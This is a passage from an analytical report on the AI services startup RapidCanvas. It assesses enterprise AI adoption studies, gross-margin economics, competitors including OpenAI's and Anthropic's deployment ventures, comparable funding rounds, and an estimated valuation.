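Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, did not find that. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, all between January and June 2025. Their summary claims that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return". The underlying figures show how many organisations reached each stage:

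| Stage | General-purpose chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 5% is a share of all organisations, including the 80% that never piloted a custom tool. Wiblin (2026) points out that a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded (5% out of 20%). Challapally and colleagues also left general-purpose chatbots, which 40% of organisations had implemented, out of the "zero return" finding because they mainly help individual employees rather than improve the company's profits.

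Both the 5% and the quarter come from a very small sample. If the table is based on the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks likely, 5% is about three organisations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 16%. The quarter is even less certain, because only about ten organisations had run a pilot. With three successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%.

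The report gives two definitions of success. Next to the table, a tool counts as successful if users or executives have remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, and the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. A system that staff use every day for a modest saving could meet the second definition but not the first. Wiblin adds that a project due to become profitable in its second year would count as a failure, and BigDATAwire made a similar objection. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that six months may be too short for complex systems.

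Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the MIT NANDA study never shows how it arrived at 95%. Fortune (2025), whose article made the claim famous, reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, more than twice the numbers in the study. It also described the 5% as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", which is yet another measure of success.

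Wiblin also says the report fails to disclose a conflict of interest. It attributes failures to tools that do not learn or remember, then recommends agent systems that do and names NANDA as part of the solution. According to Wiblin, all four authors were working on such systems. RapidCanvas gives a similar explanation and sells a similar solution, so the report does not independently confirm the company's pitch.

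Challapally and colleagues define an "enterprise" as a company with more than $100 million in revenue, which is where RapidCanvas's target market begins. These companies ran the most pilots but turned the smallest share of them into full systems, and took nine months or longer to do so. "Mid-market" companies, presumably smaller than RapidCanvas's usual customers, took about 90 days. But that figure applies only to the top performers among them, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

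### Whether outside partners help

Projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools that companies built themselves. This is the finding most favourable to RapidCanvas.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. If partner projects succeed 67% of the time and internal ones 33%, the overall rate must lie between the two, yet the table implies 25%. Most likely, "deployment" was an easier test than "successful implementation". But a chart in the report labels nearly the same figures, 66% and 33%, as shares of deployments, and they add up to almost 100%. If that label is right, two-thirds of the finished systems came from partnerships, and the figures are not success rates. Challapally and colleagues also admit that they lack precise data on how many projects companies started, which is needed to calculate a success rate.

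Even with perfect data, the comparison would not show that partners cause success, because companies choose which projects to hand over. In the following invented example, partners make no difference. Easy projects succeed 80% of the time and hard ones 20%, whoever builds them. Companies give partners 80 easy projects and 20 hard ones, and do the reverse with their own teams:

- Partners finish 64 of the easy projects and four of the hard ones, or 68%.
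- Internal teams finish 16 of the easy projects and 16 of the hard ones, or 32%.

This reproduces the reported gap almost exactly, and something like it could easily happen in practice, because an employee can start an internal experiment in an afternoon and drop it a week later, while a contract with a supplier usually needs a budget, a sponsor and a clear goal. The companies may also differ, as Challapally and colleagues note, since those that hire partners may be better at buying technology. The bias could run the other way if companies keep the easy projects and give partners the difficult ones. A fair test would randomly assign approved projects to partners or internal teams.

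Many heads of procurement said in the interviews that they ignored most startup pitches, and one preferred to wait for an existing supplier's AI version. Tools that needed extensive customisation often stalled in the pilot phase. But buyers trusted referrals, which is another reason for RapidCanvas to work through private equity firms and advisers.

### What teams with working agents report

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues questioned engineers rather than executives. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in pilots with real users.

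Most of these agents have little freedom. About 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, engineers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. People also do most of the checking. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question on evaluation, 74% relied on human review and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside people. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the results.

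Reliability was the main obstacle. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Engineers described three recurring problems: they had no ready-made tests for their task, errors increased with complexity, and old systems with strict security rules limited what an agent could do. Some teams therefore let agents read data but not change it. Switching to a newer model could also break a working agent, so one team kept old models running alongside the new ones.

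This supports RapidCanvas's view that the hard part comes after the prototype and needs engineers. It also means extra work for clients, because the people qualified to check an agent's output are usually the client's own experts, whose time the subscription doesn't cover. It is still unclear how well such checking works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on it is theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks.

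Pan and colleagues looked for teams with working systems, partly through their own professional contacts, so their study cannot show how many projects fail. It is also a year old, and today's models can work through far longer tasks. Teams may now allow more than ten steps, but better models alone do not solve the lack of ready-made tests for one client's process.

### Why the results differ

Most of these figures can be true at once. For example, a hypothetical distributor with $400 million in revenue and 900 employees might have about 350 employees using a chatbot, some on personal accounts. It might also have one forecasting system in daily use, two stalled pilots, and no change in profits.

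This distributor counts as an AI user in the Census Bureau's survey. In RSM's terms, it has "partly integrated" AI. In McKinsey's, it uses AI regularly but is not scaling it across the enterprise. Challapally and colleagues might well have counted it among the 95%. RapidCanvas could also accurately describe it as a company with a budget and two stalled pilots.

Survey results also depend on who answers. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) cites a survey of individuals in which 41% used generative AI for work in November 2025, while only 18% of firms reported using AI around the same time. Part of the gap arises because firms that use AI are larger than average and account for 32% of employment. Some of the rest comes from workers using AI without their managers' approval or knowledge. Challapally and colleagues found that employees regularly used personal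 AI tools at over 90% of companies, although only 40% of companies had bought a subscription. Executives can also be too optimistic. In RSM's survey, 85% of respondents agreed that their leaders were more enthusiastic about AI than their employees were.

Reported returns are higher than measured ones because saving time does not by itself raise earnings. If an accountant saves four hours a week, the company earns more only if it uses those hours for something valuable or pays for fewer of them. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, yet most companies had not seen earnings grow. RSM found that 97% were satisfied with the value AI delivered, but the most common reasons were having a clear strategy, the right technology and enough infrastructure, which describe preparation rather than results. In Pan and colleagues' survey, only 39% of teams had compared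 their agent with existing software or human work, a comparison needed to measure the agent's benefit.

### How much of the market claim holds

The part about budgets holds. Most mid-sized companies that use AI are spending substantial sums and plan to spend more.

The claim that few companies have moved beyond proofs of concept is out of date for AI in general. Most of RSM's respondents have AI somewhere in their operations, and McKinsey's figures show companies scaling it faster than a year ago. The claim is still broadly true of the custom applications and agents that RapidCanvas sells for use in companies' core processes. Among RSM's American respondents, all of whom used AI, 38% had fully embedded it in core processes. If they are typical of the 37% of large American firms that use AI, only about 14% of all large American firms have done so. This estimate is rough because the two surveys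 define their terms differently, and the real figure could be well above or below it.

The claimed staff shortage exists at many companies that have not started using AI, but is doubtful at those already using it. The expectation of a return within six to 12 months is based on RapidCanvas's own conversations.

RapidCanvas therefore has a large market, but many of the companies in it have yet to run a pilot. These companies may be harder to persuade than those whose chief executives are impatient with a stalled project. The companies furthest ahead may need RapidCanvas less, since ICTbusiness reports that larger organisations are starting to reconsider what they buy and what they can build themselves.

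## The cost of engineers, the competitors and comparable funding rounds

The two new investors gave different reasons for buying shares. Kharbanda of Vertex pointed to customers who keep adding uses and to a platform that "compounds with every deployment", as Salivio reported. Ananth of Hitachi Ventures was more interested in costs and expects work that starts out custom to become repeatable. Ananth said this would move RapidCanvas "from services economics toward software economics".

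The two reasons can conflict. RapidCanvas charges by the number of users, not applications, so if a client adds a second application for the same employees, RapidCanvas does more work for the same fee. Expansion raises revenue only if it brings in new users, for instance from another department. Kharbanda said customers were expanding into new functions as well as new uses, so some probably add users.

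### Gross margin and an invented client

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering a product or service. For a managed AI service, these costs are mostly engineers' pay and computing, including fees for language models. The remainder has to cover sales, product development and administration before the company makes any profit.

Investors value a dollar of software revenue more highly than a dollar of consulting revenue because serving one more software customer costs little, while a consultancy needs roughly twice as many consultants to double its revenue. If each has $10 million in revenue, a software company with a 75% gross margin has $7.5 million left after direct costs, and a consultancy with a 35% margin has $3.5 million.

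RapidCanvas is somewhere between the two. In a hypothetical example, a client pays $400,000 a year, the engineers' time costs RapidCanvas $225,000 and computing costs $40,000. That leaves $135,000, a gross margin of about 34%. If reusing earlier work cuts the engineers' time by 60%, their cost falls to $90,000 and the margin rises to about 68%. The table shows the margin under different assumptions.

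| Case | Subscription | Engineers | Computing | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reuse | $400,000 | $225,000 | $40,000 | 34% |
| Reuse saves 60% of all engineers' time | $400,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 | 68% |
| Reuse saves 60% of building time but no upkeep | $400,000 | $135,000 | $40,000 | 56% |
| Reuse saves 60% of all time, and competition lowers the price | $300,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 | 57% |
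| Reuse saves 60% of all time, and the client adds an equally demanding application but no users | $400,000 | $180,000 | $40,000 | 45% |
| No reuse, but engineers cost half as much | $400,000 | $112,500 | $40,000 | 62% |

The third case assumes that engineers spend two-thirds of their time building. It is the closest to RapidCanvas's claim, because the company's 60% figure covers building an application but not maintaining it.

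The last case matters because most of RapidCanvas's employees work in India, where lower wages could give the company a margin close to a software company's even without reuse. A competitor could copy that advantage by hiring in the same cities, and RapidCanvas would still need more engineers for every new client. To tell whether a high margin came from reuse or lower wages, an investor would need to know how many hours engineers spend on each application and whether that number is falling.

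RapidCanvas has not published those hours, its gross margin, the number of its field AI engineers, its average subscription or its computing costs. Its investors have probably seen some of these figures.

### Palantir's record

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and large companies, is the best-known company to combine software with engineers who work at the client's offices. Its accounts show that this combination can become very profitable.

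Simply Statistics' *Palantir Shows Its Cards* (2020) put Palantir's gross margin at about 72% in 2018 and 67% in 2019. In the first quarter of 2026, Palantir (2026) reported revenue of $1,633 million and direct costs of $216 million, a gross margin of 87%. The margin was up from 80% a year earlier because revenue had grown by 85% and direct costs by 25%. Hitachi Ventures hopes to see this kind of change at RapidCanvas.

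The earlier margins understated the cost of running the business. Palantir's sales and marketing costs almost equalled its gross profit, and it had lost money every year. The company warned investors that winning a customer took a lot of time and money. Euromoney's *Palantir puts itself above Silicon Valley* also criticised the "contribution margin" in the company's share prospectus, a measure that leaves out many running expenses.

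A company that uses engineers to help sell its product has some choice about how to record their pay. If it counts their work on a trial as a sales cost, it reports a higher gross margin for the same spending. RapidCanvas could treat its two-day workshop this way, because specialists run it before the client subscribes. Gross margin is therefore more informative when compared with sales costs. Both measures have improved at Palantir, where sales and marketing took only about 23% of gross profit in early 2026.

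But Palantir is one exceptional success, and it was already well over a decade old in 2018. Its record shows that a company can start with engineers on site and end up with software margins, but gives little evidence of how often that happens or whether it works with clients as small as many that RapidCanvas wants.

### Whether custom work stays labour-intensive

The AI laboratories now employ many people to do similar work. OpenAI places one to five engineers with each client team for months or years, according to 赵 (Zhao)'s *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI has early access to its own best models, so it would presumably be among the first to stop sending engineers if better models had removed the need for them on site.

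One of its examples is the Spanish bank BBVA, whose own team had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer helped the team redesign it, partly by adding agents that check the work of other agents, and accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%. BBVA is a founding partner of OpenAI's deployment business, so it isn't a neutral source. Still, the improvement came from an engineer who knew how to design such a system, and that kind of labour is hard to automate.

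Hiring enough of these engineers is also a problem. In November, The Information's *Anthropic's PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that AI laboratories and private equity firms were still working out how to do so for their joint ventures. RapidCanvas's centres in India and Brazil may help it hire them.

One answer to concerns about the cost of engineers is that AI coding tools have made programming much cheaper. Alfred Lin, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia, told Fortune (2026) in an article about the startup Rowspace that "the marginal line of code is very cheap to produce". If that is right, a small team can handle more clients than it could a few years ago.

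Both arguments are probably correct about different parts of the job. Coding tools do little to shorten interviews with clerks, disputes between managers about which rule applies, or the wait for access to a client's database. As programming gets cheaper, these tasks take up a larger share of the cost. RapidCanvas hopes to reduce them too, by having agents search a client's systems for rules and by storing what its engineers learn. The Enterprise Context Engine therefore matters more to its margins than the tools that write code.

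Every other supplier also has access to cheap code. When all suppliers' costs fall, they tend to pass much of the saving on to clients because they compete on price, as in the case where the subscription drops to $300,000. Lin said Sequoia now looks for companies that improve their products quickly, and asks whether that speed creates lasting advantages such as network effects (each new customer makes the product more useful to the others).

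RapidCanvas's best candidate for such an advantage is its library of skills, which can grow with each project and serve every client. The stored context can't be used across clients because RapidCanvas promises not to share one client's definitions and rules with another. It can make the next application cheaper for the same client, but a new client starts with none. Kharbanda's remark about a platform that compounds therefore applies across clients only to the generic part of the product.

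### Clients that build for themselves

Clients can use the same coding tools. A hypothetical manufacturer might hire one good engineer for $180,000 a year, including benefits, and spend $40,000 on computing and language models. The total would be $220,000, compared with $400,000 for the subscription in the earlier example.

Hiring an engineer makes sense only if the manufacturer can find a suitable one and keep them busy. A full-time engineer would have little to do after the first year at a company that needs two applications, but plenty at one that needs 20. This is a problem for the investment case, because the customers who add the most uses, which Vertex finds most encouraging, also have the best reason to set up their own team. They already own their applications' code, which would make the switch easier.

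BBVA's experience suggests the opposite, since a large bank with its own team could not get past 60% accuracy. But the account describes help from a single engineer. Such a company might want an expert for three months rather than a permanent subscription. RapidCanvas would have to persuade it that monitoring and improving the application are worth paying for every year.

### Consultancies and business-software suppliers

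Companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, according to Fortune (2026). Much of the services money goes to consultancies and systems integrators, the firms that connect a company's software and get it working.

RapidCanvas argues that consultancies can be slow and expensive. Rafael Quintanilla, who runs the startup Arrakis, says in Kahn (2026), *Arrakis, betting AI's biggest payoff is in industrial sectors not office work*, that consultancies often still have an incentive to sell hours. Both companies compete with consultancies, so neither is disinterested, but the incentive is real. A flat fee gives RapidCanvas the opposite incentive, to spend as few hours as it can, which helps its margin but could leave a difficult client with too little attention.

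Consultancies have long-standing clients and, increasingly, the support of AI laboratories. 赵 reported that OpenAI is putting $150 million into a partner network that includes Boston Consulting Group, Bain and Accenture. Accenture, Deloitte and PwC belong to a similar network run by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), such firms lead its work with the world's largest enterprises. RapidCanvas is therefore more likely to compete with them for a client with $8 billion in revenue than for one with $200 million.

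Suppliers of business software are also working on this problem. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, has announced an "Enterprise AI Harness" that overlaps with two of RapidCanvas's three components. Its "trusted context" brings together a company's data, definitions and knowledge of how work gets done, much like the Enterprise Context Engine. A separate control plane will let a company register its agents, evaluate their performance, control what they may do and track their cost. These functions overlap with much of the Operational Harness.

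Salesforce illustrates the idea with the question "Can we fulfill this order today?" To answer it, an agent needs the stock level, the customer's contract and the company's definition of "available". RapidCanvas could use the same example. Salesforce also argues that models will be available to everyone and that a company's own context will make the difference, so this argument no longer distinguishes RapidCanvas from much larger suppliers.

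Many of the underlying products are already on sale, but Salesforce plans to start releasing the new capabilities and the unified version in early fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027. It has not announced final prices. Someone will still have to sit with the clerks and write down the exceptions. RapidCanvas could do that work on top of Salesforce's software, since Salesforce says customers can combine parts of the product with other suppliers' technology. RapidCanvas would then keep the engineering work but might lose part of the software revenue that its investors value most.

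### Startups, including another Accel company

Arrakis is the closest startup competitor in these sources. It begins with a small problem at head office, proves that the system works, then moves into field operations. One client, a shipping company, wanted to see its cash flow daily instead of monthly. Arrakis's engineers rebuilt an existing spreadsheet so that AI fills in the data and learns from the operators' corrections. Like RapidCanvas, Arrakis does not tie clients to one supplier's models.

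Arrakis usually earns about half of its fees by meeting a performance target, according to Kahn. RapidCanvas mentions outcome-based guarantees but charges a flat subscription. Clients who doubt AI may well prefer to pay for results, but a flat fee gives the supplier more predictable revenue.

Accel owns shares in both RapidCanvas and Arrakis, and Quintanilla is a former Accel vice president. Owning both reduces Accel's risk of backing the wrong one. The arrangement is less favorable to RapidCanvas, because both companies want manufacturing and energy clients, and a shareholder that receives one company's plans may also advise the other. Venture firms usually deal with this by separating the partners responsible for each investment. Nothing published suggests a dispute. Arrakis had only five customers in July, and most of the interest in it apparently came from family-controlled companies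 in Europe.

Other startups overlap with one part of RapidCanvas's service. Uvi gives AI agents information about a company, according to Stanciuc. Mimica records how employees carry out repetitive tasks, which helps a company decide what to automate. Axiamatic follows large corporate projects, such as installing a new ERP system, and warns managers when the work departs from what they agreed.

Unlike RapidCanvas, Axiamatic sells a standard product. Its founder says in *AI startup Axiamatic raises $54 million* (Lazarus, 2026) that the company can set up a first version on a customer's data in under two weeks. One customer, the manufacturing group Heico, went from one project to 20 within a year. If the same software served all 20, the additional ones probably cost Axiamatic little to support. RapidCanvas has to build at least part of each new use.

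### The AI laboratories' deployment businesses

In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, each working with private equity firms, announced businesses that send engineers into companies to build AI systems. Anthropic's venture targets mid-sized companies, as RapidCanvas does.

OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and integrators. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, with Advent, Bain Capital and Brookfield as its main partners, and OpenAI keeps majority ownership and control. The new company first agreed to buy Tomoro, which had about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* that it agreed in July to buy Northslope, which had hundreds more.

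The terms for investors are unusual. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) reported a guaranteed annual return of 17.5% over five years, which does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. On $4 billion, that would be $700 million in the first year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) had earlier reported a planned valuation of roughly $10 billion before the new investment.

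Anthropic formed its AI services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, backed by about $1.5 billion in commitments. The company launched in July as Ode with Anthropic, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026), with a team built around Fractional AI, an engineering firm it had bought in May. Parekh (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Ode had about 160 senior engineering staff by August. Ode then bought Casper Studios, another AI services firm, according to Millward's (2026) *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*.

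Anthropic describes its intended clients much as RapidCanvas describes its own. It names community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems that could benefit from AI but lack the staff to build and run it. The method is also much the same, with a small team learning how the business works and then building something around it. The announcement is good evidence of demand for what RapidCanvas sells, but it also means competition from Ode, whose commitments are about 50 times the size of RapidCanvas's Series B.

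Price may keep RapidCanvas and Ode from competing directly for a while. Most of Ode's several dozen clients pay a fixed fee to have a tool built and launched, and then own it outright, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). Fewer than 10% pay a bonus for performance, though Ode wants to raise that share. The software company LogicGate paid a few million dollars for an agent that cuts the time to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or less. A business with $150 million in revenue would struggle to justify such a fee for one project, so RapidCanvas has room to sell at lower prices. That room will shrink if Ode's costs fall.

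OpenAI's venture was still choosing its first clients in July and planned to prioritize companies that had long worked with OpenAI. This leaves many mid-sized businesses available to competitors for now.

RapidCanvas's other advantage is its independence from AI model developers. Fractional AI ended an 11-month partnership with OpenAI when it joined Anthropic's venture, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic's New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) reported. Either venture is likely to favour its parent's models when it advises clients. Some buyers dislike this. Quintanilla told Kahn about a Swiss executive who had been advised to use Microsoft's Copilot, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, and wanted someone to choose the best one.

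RapidCanvas's independence has limits, though. It used Anthropic's Claude Code in its product demonstration, so it buys an important tool from a company that now backs a direct competitor. It can change suppliers, but it can't control their prices or who gets new models first.

### Private equity as a sales channel

The same ventures complicate RapidCanvas's plan to find clients through private equity firms. The mid-sized companies these firms own often lack AI specialists, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026). OpenAI says the investment and consulting firms behind its venture sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Quartz (2026) reported that Ode's first customers would include companies owned by its backers, and Ode plans to sell well beyond that group.

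Many of the largest private equity firms have now invested in Ode or OpenAI's company. Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, Apollo, General Atlantic and Leonard Green back Ode, while TPG, Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield and Warburg Pincus back OpenAI's company. Anthropic and the two other lead partners in Ode each committed about $300 million. Blackstone earns money when one of its companies hires Ode, but not when that company hires RapidCanvas.

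RapidCanvas could still win work from the backers' companies. The announcements do not commit the backers to using only their own venture, and a company's managers may prefer a cheaper supplier. But smaller private equity firms with no stake in either venture look like much better partners. They often own companies at the lower end of RapidCanvas's range, which cannot afford a project costing a few million dollars. RapidCanvas has not named its partners, so it is unclear whether it already concentrates on these firms.

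Some private equity owners are also hiring their own AI experts to help their companies grow, according to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Groups Begin Placing AI Experts in Portfolio Companies* (2026). Such an expert might build the applications, or might finally have the authority to hire RapidCanvas. One expert can hardly build everything for a firm with a dozen companies, so the expert and RapidCanvas could work together.

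Selling through private equity firms also has a drawback, because a firm that brings in ten clients can ask for a discount on all ten or take them all away. When the firm sells one of those companies, the new owner may prefer another supplier. Outsiders can't judge this risk unless RapidCanvas reports how much of its revenue depends on each firm.

### Comparable rounds

RapidCanvas's $29 million Series B is fairly modest compared with other recent rounds for business AI. Mimica's round was slightly smaller, according to Paladin Capital Group's *Mimica raises $26.2m to make AI agents actually work* (2025), while Axios (2025) reported a much larger one for Maven AGI.

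| Company | Business | Round | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimica | Recording how employees do repetitive tasks | Series B, September 2025 | $26.2 million |
| RapidCanvas | Custom AI applications with engineers | Series B, October 2026 | $29 million |
| Dust | Tools for teams to use AI together | Series B | $40 million |
| Maven AGI | AI agents for customer support | Series B, June 2025 | $50 million |
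| Arrakis | AI for industrial companies, with engineers | Series A, July 2026 | $30 million |
| Rowspace | AI for investment and finance | Seed and Series A combined, announced February 2026 | $50 million |
| Axiamatic | Monitoring large corporate projects | Stage not stated, announced March 2026 | $54 million |

Reporters write about large rounds more often than small ones, so the typical Series B is probably smaller than this group of companies suggests.

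A smaller round is also not necessarily worse, because a company with much of its staff in India can hire more people for the same money, and founders who raise less usually give up less of the company. Still, the comparison suggests that investors did not treat RapidCanvas as one of the year's most sought-after AI startups. Arrakis raised slightly more at an earlier stage, when it was seven months old and had about 15 employees. Axiamatic's announced funding exceeded the total RapidCanvas has raised since 2021.

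### An estimate of the valuation

RapidCanvas has not disclosed its valuation. If the investors bought 15% to 20% of the company, a common range for a Series B, their $29 million implies a post-money valuation of about $145 million (at 20%) to $193 million (at 15%). The company would have been worth about $116 million to $164 million before the investment.

This is an inference from the size of the round, and RapidCanvas could easily fall outside the range. Its valuation would be $290 million if demand for its shares was strong and it sold only 10%, or $116 million if it sold 25%. Arrakis is the only company in the table with a published valuation that allows a comparison. Its $30 million round valued it at $140 million post-money, so the investors bought about 21%. If RapidCanvas sold the same share, its valuation would be roughly $135 million.

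On these estimates, investors may have valued RapidCanvas, which has more than 75 clients, about the same as Arrakis, which has five. Valuations at this stage depend heavily on expected growth and on the founders, and we can infer little about value from the number of clients when nobody knows how much they pay.

The missing revenue figure matters even more. At $4 million of ARR, one of the invented figures used earlier for RapidCanvas, a valuation of $145 million to $193 million would be 36 to 48 times ARR, which would make sense only if the company kept growing very quickly for years. At $24 million of ARR, the multiple would be six to eight, which seems low for a business growing fourfold a year, unless the investors expected the cost of engineers to keep taking up much of the revenue.

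Gross margin makes just as much difference to how expensive the shares are. If ARR and revenue are both $10 million, the investors would be paying 43 to 57 times annual gross profit at a 34% margin, but 21 to 28 times at a 68% margin.
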